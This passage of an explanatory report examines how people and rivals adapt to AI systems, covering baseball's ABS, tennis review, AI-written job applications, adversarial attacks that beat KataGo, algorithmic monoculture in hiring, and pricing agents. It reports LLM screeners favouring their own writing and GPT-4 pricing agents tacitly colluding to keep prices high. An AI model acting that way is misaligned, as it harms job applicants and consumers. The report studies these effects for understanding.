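ABS was not meant to increase walks, but KSL's *The fast get faster* reports that teams averaged 3.36 walks per game in 2026, up from 3.16 in 2025. That rise of about 6 per cent, or nearly a thousand walks, took the rate to its highest in any full-length season since 2009.

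Early reports made the increase in walks look bigger than it was over the full season. In April, Fox News (2026) compared the season's walk rate so far, 9.6 per cent of plate appearances, with the 8.4 per cent for all of 2025. But walks are usually more common in the spring, and in recent seasons the rate fell by an average of 6 per cent after April, according to RotoWire's *Fantasy Baseball*. The Associated Press compared April with the previous April and found a rise of 7.3 per cent, close to the full-season figure. So the increase lasted, although Called Third (2026), a self-published statistics site, described the spike as fading by May.

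The extra walks probably came mainly from the thousands of pitches that nobody challenged, rather than from the machine's rulings. A successful challenge turns a strike into a ball if the batter made it, and a ball into a strike if the catcher or pitcher did. In the first month, the fielding side won 621 challenges and batters won 409, so reversals produced more strikes than balls.

One likely cause of the rise in walks is the new definition of the zone. FanGraphs (2026) mapped the area in which umpires called at least half of pitches strikes. For a batter six feet tall, this area shrank from roughly 454 square inches in 2025 to 439 in 2026. Before the season, the league had expected a smaller change, from 449 to 443. Early in the season, Called Third attributed 40 to 50 per cent of the rise to the changed zone, mostly at its top edge.

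Another statistic, the share of pitches in the strike zone, exaggerates the change because the league switched to the ABS zone to measure it in 2026. The share would have changed even if every pitcher had thrown the same pitches. TSN's *What we've learned so far about ABS* reports that it fell from 50.6 per cent in 2025 to 47.3 per cent early in 2026, and calls the difference huge.

Umpires may also have become warier. An overturned call appears on the stadium scoreboard, and Baltimore's manager, Craig Albernaz, thought umpires were "really cognizant of the challenges" because nobody wants to be embarrassed at work. Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing'* (2026) cites a report in The Athletic that some umpires resented being held to a "near-impossible standard". Umpires who worry about challenges will follow the new zone more closely, as the league wanted, but they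 might also start calling a ball whenever they are in doubt.

FanSided's *ABS is changing MLB umpire behavior more than anyone expected* (2026) argues that umpires changed how they called pitches before ABS was introduced. Strikes called just outside the zone made up 2.3 per cent of all pitches in 2022 and 2.1 per cent in 2024, then dropped to 1.6 per cent in 2025, when umpires knew that ABS was coming. But the league also started grading umpires more strictly in 2025, which could explain the drop equally well. The drop is also a poor explanation for the increase in walks in 2026. The walk rate stayed within its normal range in 2025, when most of the drop happened, and jumped in 2026, when the share of such strikes fell only from 1.6 to 1.5 per cent.

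There is also some evidence that umpires did not become warier. Called Third found that in the first ten days of the season, umpires called strikes on 69.7 per cent of the pitches they ruled on within two inches of the zone's edge, up from 65.7 per cent a year earlier. It concluded that pitchers were to blame, not umpires, but later described that conclusion as partly wrong.

Verducci's *Eight Early Effects of ABS On MLB* reported that hitters swung at 46.4 per cent of pitches in the opening weeks, down from 47.8 per cent in 2025. A batter who trusts the strike zone and can appeal a wrong call has less reason to swing at a borderline pitch. But hitters had been swinging more in recent years, as TSN notes, so part of the drop may be a return to normal.

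Miami Herald's *Who Holds the Early Advantage in the ABS Era?* reported in May, early in the 2026 season, that pitches down the middle had fallen by more than in any other year since tracking began 19 seasons ago. Houston's manager, Joe Espada, had a different impression, saying that more selective hitters were forcing pitchers to throw more over the middle of the plate. Pitchers were perhaps reluctant to give hitters something easy to hit, and accepted more walks instead. They also threw harder than ever in 2026, which could have made them less accurate, but fastballs had got faster for five years before that without a similar jump in walks.

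The strike zone is the best supported of these causes, though the 40 to 50 per cent estimate comes from one website and a few weeks of data. The others are hard to separate because each affects the rest. For example, when umpires call fewer high strikes, hitters learn to ignore high pitches, and pitchers who keep throwing them walk more batters.

### Catchers who can no longer fool everyone

Catchers have long practised "framing", which means catching a pitch smoothly, often while easing the glove back towards the strike zone, to get the umpire to call a strike. Like the coaching course, framing changes the score without changing the thing being measured. It doesn't affect a machine that tracks the ball, so ABS should have made the skill less valuable.

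Catchers' framing lost only part of its value. TSN reported early in the season that the 30 best framers were saving 0.565 runs per 100 innings, down nearly 20 per cent from 0.704 in 2025. Verducci explains that the drop was not larger because most wrongly called strikes still stood. In the opening weeks umpires called 861 strikes on pitches outside the zone, and batters' challenges overturned only 167 of them, or 19 per cent. In the other cases, batters missed the mistake, had no challenges left or were saving them. Detroit's manager, A.J. Hinch, pointed out that good framing can also deter the other team from challenging. A challenge system therefore leaves a lot of room for framing, and the league knowingly accepted this when it chose challenges over full automation, which players and supporters liked less.

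Catchers now need to know where the strike zone is as well as how to make a pitch that misses it look like a strike, which is called framing. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* scores the two skills separately. In its example, the umpire called a ball on a pitch that had a 46 per cent chance of being called a strike. The catcher lost 0.46 of a strike for framing, then gained 1.00 for winning a challenge, for a total of +0.54. Philadelphia's J.T. Realmuto won 81 per cent of his challenges over the season, against an average of 59 per cent.

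RotoWire also suggests that catchers who worry less about framing can concentrate on throwing out runners who try to steal a base. Stolen bases fell slightly in 2026, from 0.71 to 0.68 per team per game, but they had also fallen the year before, so ABS may not have contributed.

### Arguments move to calls nobody can challenge

An umpire can eject a player or manager from a game, often for arguing. ABS gave players a better way to dispute balls and strikes, and ejections over those calls fell by 90 per cent from 2025 to 2026. But ejections over check swings, where an umpire decides whether a batter who tried to stop partway still swung, rose by 65 per cent, and those over replay decisions rose by 89 per cent. These figures come from league data that The Athletic published and Worbowski repeats in *90 Percent Fewer Ejections*.

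Worbowski's article is a second-hand account written with AI assistance, but an independent count supports its overall picture. Grab Some Pine's *Ejections fell in baseball's first challenge season, except in the Giants dugout* (2026) draws on the box scores of every regular-season game.

| Ejected by | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plate umpire, who calls balls and strikes | 139 | 60 |
| Base umpires, who rule on most disputed check swings | 34 | 61 |
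| Total | 173 | 121 |

Total ejections fell by 30 per cent, which matches The Athletic's figure. About 110 of the 2025 ejections were over balls and strikes, so a 90 per cent fall in those would have removed about 99. The total fell by only 52, so ejections for other reasons must have risen by nearly 50, offsetting almost half of the improvement.

More than half of the reduction in ejections survived, so the data don't support the idea that people have a fixed amount of anger and simply moved it elsewhere. A simpler explanation for the ejections over check swings is that managers who would once have been ejected over a strike call in the third inning were still in the dugout when a check swing went against them in the seventh. Check swings are also easy to argue about because the rulebook doesn't define them. Once a machine has settled the balls and strikes, the remaining human judgements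 may also look worse by comparison.

Baseball has also begun testing a machine for check swings, and the test helps separate the effects of a new definition from those of a new form of oversight. KSL's *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts?* (2026) describes the test in Triple-A, the level below the major leagues. From May 2026, the Pacific Coast League let players appeal check swings to a tracking system, which counts a swing if the bat head goes more than 45 degrees past the handle. Umpires in the International League used the same standard, but players there could not appeal.

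The whiff rate (the share of swings that miss) fell from 25.3 to 24.1 per cent in the league with appeals, but only from 23.0 to 22.9 per cent in the other. The fall came almost entirely on slower and curving pitches, which most often fool batters into starting a swing and then trying to stop it.

The appeals themselves can have caused very little of this. Batters appealed only 0.25 calls per game and won 55.5 per cent, so the machine reversed about one call every seven games. A game has well over a hundred swings, so a drop of 1.2 percentage points means more than one fewer whiff per game. Unless the two leagues differed in some other way, most of the effect must have come from umpires who called fewer swings because someone might appeal, or from batters who changed how they swung.

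### Tennis officials under review

Tennis provides a cleaner test of how review affects officials, because the court lines did not change. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied top tournaments before and after 2006, when players gained the right to challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye. Cameras were already tracking balls at these tournaments before the change, so the researchers could compare the officials' calls with where the ball landed in both periods. The paper treats Hawk-Eye as a form of AI oversight, though Hawk-Eye, like ABS, measures and does not learn.

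Officials made fewer mistakes overall once players could challenge their calls. They also called more balls in, so they wrongly called balls out less often and wrongly called balls in more often.

Calling a good ball out is more embarrassing for an official than failing to call a ball that was out. The wrong call stops a rally that should have continued, and when Hawk-Eye overturns it, the players may have to replay the point while the crowd reacts. If the official wrongly stays silent, play goes on and the mistake is less conspicuous. Almog and colleagues modelled officials as having limited attention and disliking being overruled. They estimate that under review, officials cared 37 per cent more about calling a good ball out.

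That percentage depends on the model, since nobody can directly observe how much an official cares. The change in calls doesn't depend on the model, and we can look for a similar change in baseball. If plate umpires had responded to challenges by leaning towards "ball", they would have wrongly called more strikes as balls, which catchers challenge, and fewer balls as strikes, which batters challenge. Catchers did succeed more often than batters, and they accounted for most of the growth in challenges over the season. But this is only weak evidence that umpires leaned towards "ball", because catchers also have the best view of the pitch.

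The change in tennis reduced total errors and was on the whole a success, but it also gave players whose game depended on hitting close to the lines a small advantage that nobody had decided to give them. Similar unintended effects could occur wherever a machine reviews people's decisions. A doctor who knows that software will check for missed tumours but not for unnecessary biopsies has a reason to order more biopsies, even if the software never overrules anyone.

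### Job applications that AI can write

A tailored cover letter used to be evidence of an applicant's ability and interest, because they had to take the time to read the advertisement closely and explain how they would do the work. Language models can now write such a letter in seconds.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the result on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post jobs and freelancers apply with written proposals. They used a language model to score how closely each application was tailored to its job. Before language models became widely available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications, but afterwards they were not.

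The researchers then built a model of this market and simulated what would happen if written applications carried no information about ability. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19 per cent less often than in the market before language models, and those in the bottom fifth were hired 14 per cent more often. These two figures estimate what losing the signal could do, while the fall in what employers would pay for a tailored application comes from real hiring decisions.

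Raising the standard does not help with letters as it did with the exam. Every exam candidate could add the same 10 points, so a higher pass mark corrected the results. But a language model helps a poor writer far more than a good one, and if everyone's letter scores about 90 out of 100, no pass mark will separate the good writers from the poor ones.

The employers on Freelancer.com were people. Applicants have a further reason to use a language model when the employer also uses one to screen them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models tend to rate résumés they wrote higher than ones written by people or other models, even when the quality is similar. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates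 who wrote their own résumés. Once applicants know this, they will try to find out which model the employer uses. Knowing which model to use has nothing to do with the job, but a firm that retrained its screener on the people it had hired could end up selecting for it as if it were merit.

### When adaptation is real improvement

The exam example has so far assumed that the extra points reflect no learning. If the coaching course had taught candidates the subject, the 40 per cent who passed would all have deserved to, and by raising the pass mark the board would have punished people for learning. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) objects to treating every response to a published rule as gaming. Rules are often meant to change what people do, and the designer's job is to make honest effort the most effective response.

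They consider a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. The student can spend an hour studying, which improves both, or cheat on one of them. Suppose an hour of studying adds $s_T$ points to the test and $s_H$ to the homework, while an hour of cheating adds $a$ points to the test or $b$ to the homework. Some weighting of the two scores will make studying the best use of the hour if and only if

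$$\frac{s_T}{a} + \frac{s_H}{b} \ge 1.$$

For example, suppose studying adds 6 points to each of a student's two scores, while cheating adds 10 to only one. A teacher who grades only the test rewards cheating more, by 10 points to 6. If the teacher adds the two scores together, studying earns 12 points and cheating still earns 10. Studying raises either score more slowly than cheating does, but it earns more in total because it raises both. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any scheme, however complicated, can make a given kind of effort the best choice, a simple weighted sum can too, provided that a higher score never hurts under the original scheme.

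This reply fits much of what happened in baseball. Hitters who stop swinging at bad pitches have improved at a skill the sport has always valued, and catchers who learn the true zone have gained a more honest skill than framing. The tennis officials made fewer mistakes in total, so they evidently paid more attention. These changes were improvements by each sport's own standards, even if some spectators prefer hits to walks.

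It works less well for the cover letters. An applicant who uses AI to write one may be showing a skill that is useful in the job, and a firm that expects its staff to use AI could reasonably reward it. But nearly everyone can now do it, so it doesn't help the firm choose between them. Say the "test" is an interview and the "homework" is a letter. An hour of learning about the work still adds 6 points to each, and an hour of faking the interview still adds 10, but an hour of using AI on the letter now adds 60. The left side of the inequality falls from 1.2 to 0.7, and no weighting of the letter and the interview makes learning about the work raise the total score most. The firm would have to make the interview harder to fake, or find another measure that an hour of real preparation improves more than an hour of faking does.

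## How rivals exploit, copy and escalate

Rivals care how well an institution's AI performs because they gain when it does badly. Job applicants also adapt to a screening system, but they do so to get the job, and most don't care how well it works. Rivals can search for the AI's weaknesses or copy its methods, and if enough of them copy it, the contest changes.

### Patterns that disappear when someone exploits them

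Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that a system undermines itself when it optimises as if nobody will respond. They trace this "solipsistic" approach to three assumptions that AI developers rarely state. The first, exogeneity, is that the system's actions don't affect how its environment behaves. The second, stationarity, is that the world after deployment will resemble the data used for training and testing. The third, singleton framing, is that other agents are just part of the environment, to be predicted like the weather.

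A weather-forecasting system can safely make all three assumptions, but an AI football manager can't make any of them, because opponents watch recordings of its matches and change their tactics.

Let $J_{\text{train}}$ be a policy's score on past data and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ its score once others have responded. The difference between them is what Trivedi and colleagues call the "train-test-deploy gap". Optimisation is self-undermining when the change that most improves $J_{\text{train}}$ makes $J_{\text{deploy}}$ worse. If $\theta$ is how hard the system exploits some pattern, and $\pi_j$ is the policy of rival $j$, then

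$$\frac{dJ_{\text{deploy}}}{d\theta} = \left.\frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial \theta}\right|_{\text{rivals fixed}} + \sum_j \frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial \pi_j}\,\frac{d\pi_j}{d\theta}.$$

The first term on the right is what the system would gain if its rivals carried on as before. The sum is the effect of their responses. If those responses hurt the system enough, they outweigh the gain.

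Suppose old matches show that attacks down the left work so well that a team sending every attack that way would expect one extra goal per match. Opponents respond by moving defenders across, so a team that sends a share $x$ of its attacks down the left actually gains $x(1 - 1.25x)$ goals per match.

| Share of attacks down the left | Extra goals predicted from old matches | Extra goals after opponents respond |
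|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −0.25 |

Based on the old data, the team should send every attack down the left. In practice it does best when it sends 40 per cent of them there, and above 80 per cent it does worse than if it had ignored the pattern.

This explains how self-undermining can happen, but not how common it is. Trivedi and colleagues' formal result assumes that rivals respond strongly and that their responses hurt the system. That is reasonable in football, where opponents adapt to win, but less so in settings such as a hospital booking system, which may work better once patients have learned to use it.

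They also argue that rivals adapt faster when they are exploited harder, because those who lose more have more reason to change. But rivals need time to work out what is beating them. Wickersham wins promotion in each of G2OAT's first two seasons, so most of its opponents are new every year and meet it only twice in the league. If Wickersham stayed in one division for ten years, its rivals would have much more to study.

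### Could the system predict the responses?

One objection is that a capable enough system would predict the responses. In the example, it would only have to learn how quickly defenders move across, then stop at 40 per cent.

Trivedi and colleagues reply that prediction has limits that more capability won't remove. Nobody has data on how rivals treat a system that has never existed before. Rivals who know that a system is predicting them can react to the prediction. There are also far too many combinations of possible responses to model, and the usual shortcut is to treat the other agents as fixed, which brings back the original mistake. They point to financial markets, where decades of better models have not produced reliable long-range forecasts because traders act on any pattern they find. (They have a separate argument about legitimacy, which would apply even if prediction worked.)

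The lack of data seems temporary for a system that keeps learning. G2OAT re-plans throughout every match, so it could notice within minutes that a defender is moving across. The other limits are real, but in a contest the system may only need to predict its rivals better than they predict it.

A system doesn't always need to predict its opponent. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each side has a strategy, often a random mixture, that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. No goalkeeper can outguess a penalty taker who mixes left and right in the correct proportions. Poker programs trained to approximate such strategies have beaten professionals. But the system gets this safety by exploiting its opponent's patterns less than it could. A penalty taker who sticks to the mixture, for example, gives up the chance to take advantage of a goalkeeper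 who always dives left.

A program that learns by playing against itself can become far better than any human and still be a long way from a strategy that no opponent can exploit, even though this kind of training can in theory produce one.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, by having them play repeatedly against a frozen copy of it. The attacking programs could use KataGo's neural network to predict its replies, but otherwise had to follow the normal rules.

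One attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games, though only when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

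Go programs play better when they examine more positions before each move. At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best humans, but a program trained to beat it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. At ten million positions, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacking program still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacking program took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

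Amateurs could beat the attacking program at Go. It beat KataGo only because it had found something KataGo misjudged. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the program's game records and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which normally makes winning hopeless for the player who gives it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

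KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way. The original attacker stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later tested three kinds of defence against newly trained attackers.

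| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, after a year of training on the known attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after further training of this kind | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program with a different type of neural network (a vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

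The 91 per cent came from a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The other attackers in the table used variations on the ring, which a human who knows about it can easily counter. Tseng and colleagues found that it was easy to defend against any one attack, but the defences did not work against the next variation.

The defences did make attacks harder, and so did extra search. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the same research, reports that one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 per cent when the system searched 4,096 positions per move to 27 per cent when it searched 65,536. This is evidence against the simple claim that stronger systems are easier to exploit. Training against more varied opponents may also help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that this variety made agents in a fighting game harder to exploit,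 although people could still beat them fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks well.

The attacks on Go programs date from 2022 to 2024, and today's programs might fare differently. But the attacks show that a program can play at a superhuman level on average and still have a weakness that an opponent can find by searching.

A rival football club would find it much harder to discover a weakness than the Go attackers did. The attackers could play as many games as they liked against a copy that never changed, while a club in Wickersham's division plays the system only twice a season in the league, and it may change between matches. Finding a weakness would be much easier if JustLaw sold G2OAT to other clubs, because any buyer could practise against its own copy. The Go expert's success also suggests that once somebody has found a weakness, others could learn to exploit it from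 recordings.

### Two clubs and an ugly tactic

Most rivals would find it easier to copy a successful system than to defeat it. Suppose two clubs each earn £50 million a year when both play openly. One of them then adopts an ugly tactic that wins more matches but drives spectators away. It earns £54 million and the other club earns £36 million. If both adopt the tactic, neither has an advantage and each earns £40 million.

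| | Club B plays openly | Club B uses the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Club A plays openly | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 36, B earns 54 |
| Club A uses the tactic | A earns 54, B earns 36 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

Using the tactic earns a club £4 million more, whatever the other club does, and costs the other club £14 million. Both clubs therefore adopt it, and their combined income falls from £100 million to £80 million. This is the prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of individually sensible choices that leave everyone worse off.

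Clubs that face each other every year have a reason to hold back. A club that adopts the tactic gains £4 million once, but if the other club then uses it in every later season, the first club loses £10 million a year. Restraint is worth it if the club values next season's income at more than about 29 per cent of this season's. The threat of retaliation works less well in a league of 24 clubs, where one club's restraint does not protect a rival from the other 22. It also fails against a manager that ignores the distant future. G2OAT's promotion deadlines were at most two seasons away, so it would not count damage to the league five years later against a tactic.

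### Baseball's analytics era

Something similar happened in baseball when human decision-makers adopted statistical models. In the early 2000s, a few clubs used data to find players and tactics that others undervalued. By 2023, every team had analytics "baked into their decision-making", according to a baseball writer quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Analytics or heart*. A club that refused to use analytics would have lost more games.

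Theo Epstein led this change as an executive at the Boston Red Sox and then the Chicago Cubs, and ended long championship droughts at both. Sports Illustrated's *Theo Epstein believes he's part to blame for what analytics have done* (2020) reported his regrets as he left the Cubs. The radio station WUKY (2020) quoted him more fully as saying that executives like him had "unwittingly had a negative impact on the aesthetic value of the game".

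Epstein later became a consultant to Major League Baseball. Audacy's *Theo Epstein wants general managers to scale back on analytics* reports that he wanted to ask general managers to "take your team hat off" and think about the industry as a whole. This describes the two-club problem. It also suggests why such an appeal is unlikely to work by itself, since each general manager must then go back to competing for their own club.

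League statistics support only part of the usual complaint that analytics filled baseball games with strikeouts, walks and home runs, which leave the fielders little or nothing to do.

| Average per team per game | 2003 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikeouts | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Walks | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Home runs | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Strikeouts rose by about 40 per cent, but walks did not rise. Home runs were unusually common in 2019, partly because the ball met less air resistance. Strikeouts had also been increasing for decades before most clubs hired analysts. McWade (2021) points out in a personal blog post, *Seven Practices Baseball Teaches (Or Not) About Organizational Change*, that much of the decline in the game's appeal merely coincided with the growth of analytics.

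An opinion piece in Troy Media complains that analysts told baseball managers to stop trying to steal bases because the likely gain didn't justify the risk. Clubs also used data on where each batter hit the ball to move infielders there in advance, a tactic called the shift. Many batters responded by trying to hit the ball over the infielders, which produces more home runs but also more missed swings. Both sides were responding sensibly to each other, and spectators saw fewer balls in play.

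In 2023 the league changed the rules for everyone. Two infielders now had to stand on each side of second base when the pitcher threw. A clock gave pitchers 15 seconds to begin throwing with the bases empty and 20 with a runner on base. The league also made stealing easier by enlarging the bases and limiting how often a pitcher could try to catch a runner off base.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
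| Average nine-inning game | 3 hours 4 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Stolen bases | 2,486 | 3,503 |
| Share of at-bats ending in a hit | 24.3% | 24.8% |
| Strikeouts per team per game | 8.4 | 8.6 |

Baseball's pitch clock had the effect the league wanted almost immediately. In the Knowledge at Wharton podcast *Analytics, Rule Changes and Baseball's Revival*, Epstein discusses how it changed the pace of play. A pitcher who benefits from long rests between pitches has no reason to shorten them while opponents keep theirs, but a clock shortens them for everyone at once.

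Stolen bases rose by 41 per cent. The new rules made stealing a better bet, so the same calculations that had led clubs' analysts to advise against it now supported it. The limit on shifts seems to have had much less effect. Hits became only slightly more common, and strikeouts, the main complaint, went up. The league made all these changes in the same year, so the figures can't cleanly separate their effects.

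### When every rival uses the same system

If rivals all buy the same AI system, they share its mistakes, whereas clubs that copied baseball's analytics still hired their own analysts, who made different ones. People often compare this shared weakness to monoculture in farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop. The Go attack lends the comparison some support, because people used it to beat several other programs trained in much the same way as KataGo.

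Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing a system can do harm even if nothing goes wrong. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

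If both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses second always gets the algorithm's second choice. If it had its own evaluator, it would often get that evaluator's first choice, because the two evaluators would sometimes disagree about who was best. A separate evaluator can therefore be more useful to the second firm than the shared algorithm, even if it is slightly less accurate.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each of two firms will adopt regardless of what the other does, although both would do better if neither adopted it. The theorem assumes that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is on average better than the second on that list. It also assumes that a firm choosing second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate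 ranking.

The proof starts with an algorithm only as accurate as the human evaluators, which is then improved until a firm whose rival uses it gets the same average result from the algorithm as from its own evaluator. By the second condition, the firm would do better if both firms used evaluators. A tiny further improvement in the algorithm makes both firms adopt it, but leaves them worse off than if they had both used evaluators.

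For example, suppose two clubs each want to sign one of three strikers, worth 100, 50 and 0. Each club's scouts rank the best striker first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. (The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of players in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's likelihood by 0.5 for the scouts and 0.46 for the algorithm.) The table shows the average value of the striker a club signs.

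| | Other club uses its scouts | Other club uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Club uses its scouts | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Club uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

This is the same trap as the ugly tactic, even though neither club has behaved badly. Each club does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both use it and end up with 61.8 instead of 62.1.

The loss is tiny, however, and the trap exists only if the algorithm ranks the best striker first between about 59.3 and 60.5 per cent of the time. If it is less accurate, a club whose rival uses it does better with its own scouts. If it is more accurate, both clubs gain from sharing it. A truly superhuman algorithm would be well above this range.

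Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that there is a limit to how much value is lost when firms each choose their own source of advice on hiring. For any number of firms, the total value of the people hired in an equilibrium, where no firm can gain by switching sources alone, is at least half of what the firms could get by coordinating their choices. This requires every source to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources are badly biased, there may be no limit. Losing up to half the possible value would still be serious, and the calculation leaves out the effects on people nobody hires.

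Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different AI models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Buying models from different suppliers may therefore provide less independence than it seems to.

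They then simulated a job market with real résumés and job descriptions, using human ratings to judge the candidates. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst at hiring the best candidates when they all used one randomly chosen model, which is consistent with Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory. They did best when each used one of the latest models. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this. Candidates who got jobs did better when all firms shared one model, because a favoured candidate received several offers and could choose.

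In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had judged independently. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in about four million real applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so a bad session can affect several applications. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were not recommended for any of them. At the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent, independent decisions would have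 produced about 3 per cent. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were turned down for all ten, also more than chance would predict.

The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 of these applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52, but some would have had to apply very widely to find one they passed. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that an applicant would need 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

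The pymetrics study contrasts its results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and found that repeated rejection was about as common as chance would predict. The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers that judged them separately would reject some of the same people. The pymetrics data show that outcomes were unusually alike, but not how much of this came from shared mistakes or whether the employers hired worse people as a result.

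## What happens when the competitors are all AI systems

When every competitor delegates its decisions to an AI, each system has to adapt to others that are adapting to it. The systems may learn to compete less at the public's expense, like two shops that both keep their prices high. Or they may compete so hard that systems that mislead people drive out the rest. No football league has had only AI managers, so most of the evidence is about pricing and selling, where firms already delegate decisions to software.

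### How pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which simple learning programs set the prices. In the basic version, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and some customers still buy the more expensive one. The table shows what each firm earns per period with 100 potential customers.

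| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge what a single owner of both firms would | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A undercuts B | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

The competitive price, 1.47, is the one at which neither firm can earn more that period by changing its price alone. At 1.92, either firm can earn about 7 more by undercutting the other. But if the other firm responds with a price war, both go back to 1.47, and the firm that undercut earns about 11 less in each period of the war than it did at 1.92.

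The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each one keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, where $s$ is the set of prices that the firms charged recently and $a$ is a price it could charge next. The estimate covers profit now and in later periods. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one to see what happens. After each period it updates the estimate for the price it chose:

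$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the program just made, $s'$ is the new set of recent prices, $\alpha$ sets how fast it learns, and $\delta$ is the weight it gives to the future. The last term makes collusion possible. An undercut brings in 41.2 at once, but it also leaves one price low. If the other program has learned to answer low prices with low prices, that situation is worth little, so the estimate for undercutting eventually falls below the estimate for keeping the price up. This can happen without any communication between the programs and without any concept of collusion in either one.

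Calvano and colleagues found that the programs typically settled on prices a little below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The punishment matters because high prices alone don't prove collusion. Two badly designed programs might charge too much because neither has discovered that undercutting is profitable, and their owners would soon replace them. Adding competitors weakened the collusion, but much of it remained with three or four firms.

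The experiment's weakness was that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to finish learning, although prices began to rise much earlier. A shop that changed its prices once a day would take more than 270 years to get through 100,000 periods.

### Language models that set prices

A language model doesn't need this long training in the market, because it has already learned about business from what people have written. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of agents based on GPT-4 in the same kind of market. Before setting a price, each agent saw its costs, up to 100 periods of past results and its own earlier notes. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion, price wars or the fact that the competitor was a computer.

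The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, and how far above depended on the wording of their instructions. One set of instructions repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while another stated that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices were higher under the first set, which brought the firms close to monopoly profits. When the researchers asked, agents given the first set also answered that lower prices sell more, so the second set gave them no new information. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report similar results with the much more capable GPT-5.2.

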